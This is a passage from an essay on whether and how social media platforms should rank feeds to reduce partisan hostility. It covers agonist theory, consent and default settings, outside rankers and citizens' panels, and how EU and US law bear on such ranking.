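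A platform could avoid judging how partisans should feel by setting rules about conduct, such as demoting threats and calls to deny opponents the vote, whoever makes them. Such rules could still affect the parties unequally, because a party whose supporters break them more often would lose more reach. Loosening the rules until both parties lose the same amount would reward the worse offenders. It is fairer to check that a statement gets the same score when the names of the parties are swapped.

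### Adversaries and enemies

Some political theorists, called agonists, see conflict as a proper part of democratic politics. Chantal Mouffe, whose work Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri discuss, argues that political groups often have incompatible goals and that voters need real alternatives. She wants opponents to treat each other as adversaries with a right to fight for their position rather than as enemies to destroy. On this view, a feed that made everyone friendlier by hiding their disagreements would be bad for democracy.

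Stray largely agrees. He takes his goal from peacebuilders, who speak of transforming a conflict instead of ending it. In his interview with Hendrix, he gives democracy as an example, since people vote instead of fighting. Hendrix raises the objection that a focus on polarisation distracts from racism and attacks on democracy. Stray accepts most of it but replies that a society needs a "just peace". If people stop fighting without dealing with the injustice behind the conflict, they will probably start again.

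Mouffe gives a good account of the goal, but the feeling thermometer, the usual measure of affective polarisation, doesn't match it. Suppose one Republican rates Democrats at 10 out of 100 and would defend their right to govern if they won. Another rates them at 40 and wants their votes thrown out. Mouffe would prefer the first attitude, even though the second Republican would count as less polarised on the thermometer. The polarisation index in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge has the same limitation.

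A platform that wants constructive conflict should therefore also ask users whether their opponents have a right to compete and to govern, and check whether users still follow politics and take part in it. If the thermometer gap narrows because people no longer see political arguments, that is a failure by Stray's own standard. A feed can make only a limited contribution to a just peace, such as not hiding people who protest against an unfair housing law, since it can't repeal the law itself.

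### If no ranking is neutral

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to breaking Facebook's rules, the more people engage with it, and he called this a "natural pattern". Moehring and colleagues reply that the pattern is not natural, because ranking influences what creators make and what users get the chance to engage with.

A common argument for re-ranking is that a platform will influence readers anyway, so it may as well influence them for the better. A platform has more posts than anyone can read, so it has to put them in some order. Every order favours some posts over others and may affect how readers feel. Even a chronological feed favours people who post constantly.

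The premises are right, but they don't justify the conclusion. A history teacher has to choose books, and any selection may affect her pupils' politics. That doesn't entitle her to choose books in order to change how her pupils will vote. Because she can't avoid choosing, she owes people a good reason for her choice.

On this argument, though, if a company discovers that giving replies a high weight makes its users more hostile, it can't keep the weight and claim that it is only giving people what they want. Facebook accepted an independent report's conclusion that people had used its platform to stir up division and violence in Myanmar. A company that knows about such effects is partly responsible for them, even if it never intended them.

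A platform that wants less hostility has at least three options, which differ in how directly they aim at people's feelings:

- It can stop rewarding hostility, for example by giving predicted comments no weight when it ranks political posts.
- It can reward something about the post, such as careful reasoning or approval from both sides.
- It can predict how each post will change the reader's feelings towards the other party, and rank by that.

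Even if a platform could perfectly predict how posts change partisans' feelings, there is a strong reason not to rank by those predictions, because doing so can penalise accurate reporting. Suppose a newspaper accurately reports corruption in the Democratic Party, and Republicans who read the report feel colder towards Democrats. Dropping the weight on comments might reduce the report's reach, along with that of every other political post that people argue about. Rewarding careful reasoning would probably help it. But ranking by the predicted effect on feelings would push it down, and more convincing evidence would push it down further.

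Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri recommend that, in sensitive contexts, platforms stop optimising for signals such as comments, shares and time spent. This is easier to defend than trying to change how partisans feel, because the platform doesn't need a view about how warmly anyone should feel. A platform could also take the polarisation term Stray proposed and use it only as a safeguard, penalising a ranking that leaves users more hostile than a comparison group without rewarding one that makes them friendlier. It would still have to choose which feed the comparison group sees, and neither a chronological feed nor last year's ranking is neutral.

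### Consent and paternalism

Hendrix told Stray that a critic might accuse him of wanting an "algorithmic nanny state". Stray answered that people's freedom to read and post what they like is important, but so are accurate information and constructive debate, and that societies always have to balance such values. This is reasonable, but he didn't say where the balance lies or who should decide.

A feed that made people less hostile would also not quite be paternalistic, because much of the benefit would go to the neighbours and colleagues who have to deal with them. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, as a seat-belt law does. A noise limit, which protects other people, is a closer comparison. The feed is therefore easier to justify, provided that other people do benefit. But a noise limit restricts what people do, whereas this feed would try to change what they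 feel, which most people regard as their own business.

Meaningful consent would settle much of the problem, but it is hard to obtain. Facebook relied only on its general data policy for its emotional contagion experiment, and few users read such policies. A platform also cannot ask permission every time it adjusts a weight. It could ask for more explicit consent the more directly it aims at feelings. A public notice might be enough for dropping the weight on comments, but users should have to opt in before a platform estimates how much each of them dislikes the other party and ranks posts to change that.

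Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave informed consent, but Stray and colleagues did not tell them which ranking they had. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether feeds designed to reduce hostility still work when people know what the feeds are for. A Republican who learns that her feed is meant to improve her opinion of Democrats might become suspicious of the reasonable Democrats in it. If a feed reduces hostility only while its purpose is secret, a platform shouldn't use it.

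People would probably object less to "we show fewer insults aimed at either party", because they would know what will change and could judge the result. A company should treat it as a warning sign if it would be embarrassed to announce the purpose of its ranking.

### Companies, users and defaults

Companies make nearly all these decisions. They have the data, they can test a change on millions of people, and they can reverse it the same day. But they earn money from attention, and few of them know the politics of every country they operate in. Stray told Hendrix about an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, where people who stayed off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance became more polarised than those who stayed on. The researchers traced this to people's very uniform offline social circles, since Facebook had been exposing them to a wider range of people. A rule designed for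 American politics could easily do harm there.

Few users adjust how their feeds are ranked when platforms let them, although leaving the decision to users sounds fairer. According to Cunningham and colleagues, only a few per cent of users on most platforms use any ranking controls apart from following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

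An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, shows how much default settings matter. Only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent left them hidden when they had to opt out. If everyone who didn't opt in had wanted to see like counts, far fewer than 35 per cent would have left them hidden, so a company can't treat inaction as approval. But about 65 per cent switched the counts back on, so people will change a setting when the default takes away something they care about.

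Suppose a new feed narrows the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees for everyone who uses it, and people turn it on or off as often as they did hidden like counts. It would narrow the average gap across the platform by about 0.01 degrees if users had to turn it on, and by about 0.5 degrees if it were on by default. Whoever chooses the default therefore largely determines how much the feed changes partisans' feelings, even if every user is free to leave it.

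Platforms could make choosing easier. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that measures such as prompts and more visible buttons had increased the use of controls as much as tenfold. Moehring and colleagues suggest asking people about their preferences when they sign up or after a major change to the ranking. They point out that existing controls often seem to have little or no effect on the feed, which gives people good reason not to use them. A platform could even have no default and require every new user to pick one of several feeds, but it would still decide which feeds to offer and how to describe them.

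Giving users more choice over their feeds won't necessarily reduce hostility. When Milli and colleagues simulated a feed from the tweets that users said they wanted, the feed was less angry mainly because it left out political opponents. A user may decide, after careful thought, that they don't want to hear from Republicans at all. A platform that respects this choice may do nothing to improve relations between the parties.

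### Outside rankers and citizens' panels

Users could also choose who ranks their feed, much as they choose a newspaper. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that outsiders can re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit for people who agree to it. Alexandria, a browser extension built by researchers, re-ranks X according to values the user picks from a list of 78. Bonsai, a research system for Bluesky, lets people describe in ordinary language the feed they want, then adjust how it finds, filters and ranks posts.

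In a small trial, Bonsai's users found new material and filtered out toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. That is a serious drawback, because few people change even a simple setting. Some participants at a workshop held by Cunningham and colleagues hoped that AI assistants would get more people to say what they want, but others doubted that people would write whole sentences to an assistant.

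Outside rankers also create problems. They need to see everything in a user's feed, including posts by friends who never agreed to share them with another company. If a ranker runs as a browser extension, the platform can break it by changing its website. In an open market, somebody will offer a feed full of the other party's worst moments, which may be more popular than one that promotes bridging.

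Moehring and colleagues mention another option, in which a small group of users studies how the ranking should work and the platform applies their conclusions to everyone. The platform could select this panel at random, as courts do with juries. Its members would have time to learn about the trade-offs and, unlike platforms and politicians, would not need to sell adverts or win elections. They could decide how much engagement the platform should give up for less hostility, or whether moral outrage should count against a post, but they would be much less useful for adjusting the ranking weights every week.

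Random selection doesn't protect small groups very well. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of users, a panel of 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of including nobody from that minority. On average it would include two, who could easily be outvoted on whether angry posts about discrimination deserve less reach. A platform could invite extra members from the groups that a change is most likely to affect. But the platform would still choose the question, and it could ignore the panel's answer unless it had promised to follow it.

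Regulators can force a company to act, but politicians have an interest in how voters feel about the parties, so regulators would be safer demanding evidence than setting targets for people's feelings. Moehring and colleagues want the law to make platforms publish a simplified form of their ranking weights, along with the measures they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. They also want each platform to keep a group of users on an unchanged version for at least 12 months and publish how that group compares with other users, including on conflict and well-being.

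An independent auditor would have to check these comparisons, because a company could neglect the old version until the new one looked good beside it. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their bad experiences online, which lets them check some of a company's claims without its data.

### What the law requires and allows

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators several ways to ask for evidence. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms of service, along with any options for changing them. If a bridging score strongly influenced the order of posts, a platform would presumably have to say so. But Moehring and colleagues found in March 2025 that the disclosures mostly listed signals, gave little information about weights and did not mention the metrics companies used to judge success.

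Article 38 requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A feed that estimated each user's politics would clearly involve profiling, so users would have a right to an alternative. Companies have offered chronological or other non-personalised feeds, which are often hard to find. These feeds don't have to be chronological under the article, so a platform could demote insults in them too. It can score a post for insults without knowing anything about the reader.

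Articles 34 and 35 also require these very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic debate, elections and freedom of expression. They list changes to recommender systems among the possible remedies. A regulator could ask a platform to investigate whether its ranking encourages political hostility, but neither article sets a target for how warmly citizens should feel towards each other. A platform that demoted lawful political posts too aggressively to reduce one of these risks could put freedom of expression at risk.

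The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A feed that openly demotes insults would probably not meet these conditions, but one that secretly discouraged a party's supporters from voting would come much closer.

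American governments have less room to act because the First Amendment protects platforms' speech as well as their users'. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws, but the majority wrote that a platform's choosing and ordering of posts for a feed by its own standards is protected expression, and that a state can't interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views. A law that ordered platforms to promote bridging posts could therefore be struck down, though a company would be free to promote them.

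The majority did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and applies no standards of its own. A company that deliberately promotes bridging posts may therefore have a stronger claim to protection than one that ranks only by predicted clicks.

A company that claims this protection by describing its ranking as its own speech may find it harder to avoid responsibility for the results. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court held that the law did not shield TikTok from a claim over recommending a dangerous challenge video, which had allegedly led to a child's death. Moehring and colleagues noted in March 2025 that the Supreme Court had not yet settled how far Section 230 covers recommendations.

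For the United States, they mainly propose disclosure, user choice and long experiments, and they do not guarantee that courts would uphold even these. They reserve some stronger measures, such as requiring platforms to publish estimates of the harm their recommenders do to vulnerable groups, mainly for countries where companies have weaker speech rights.
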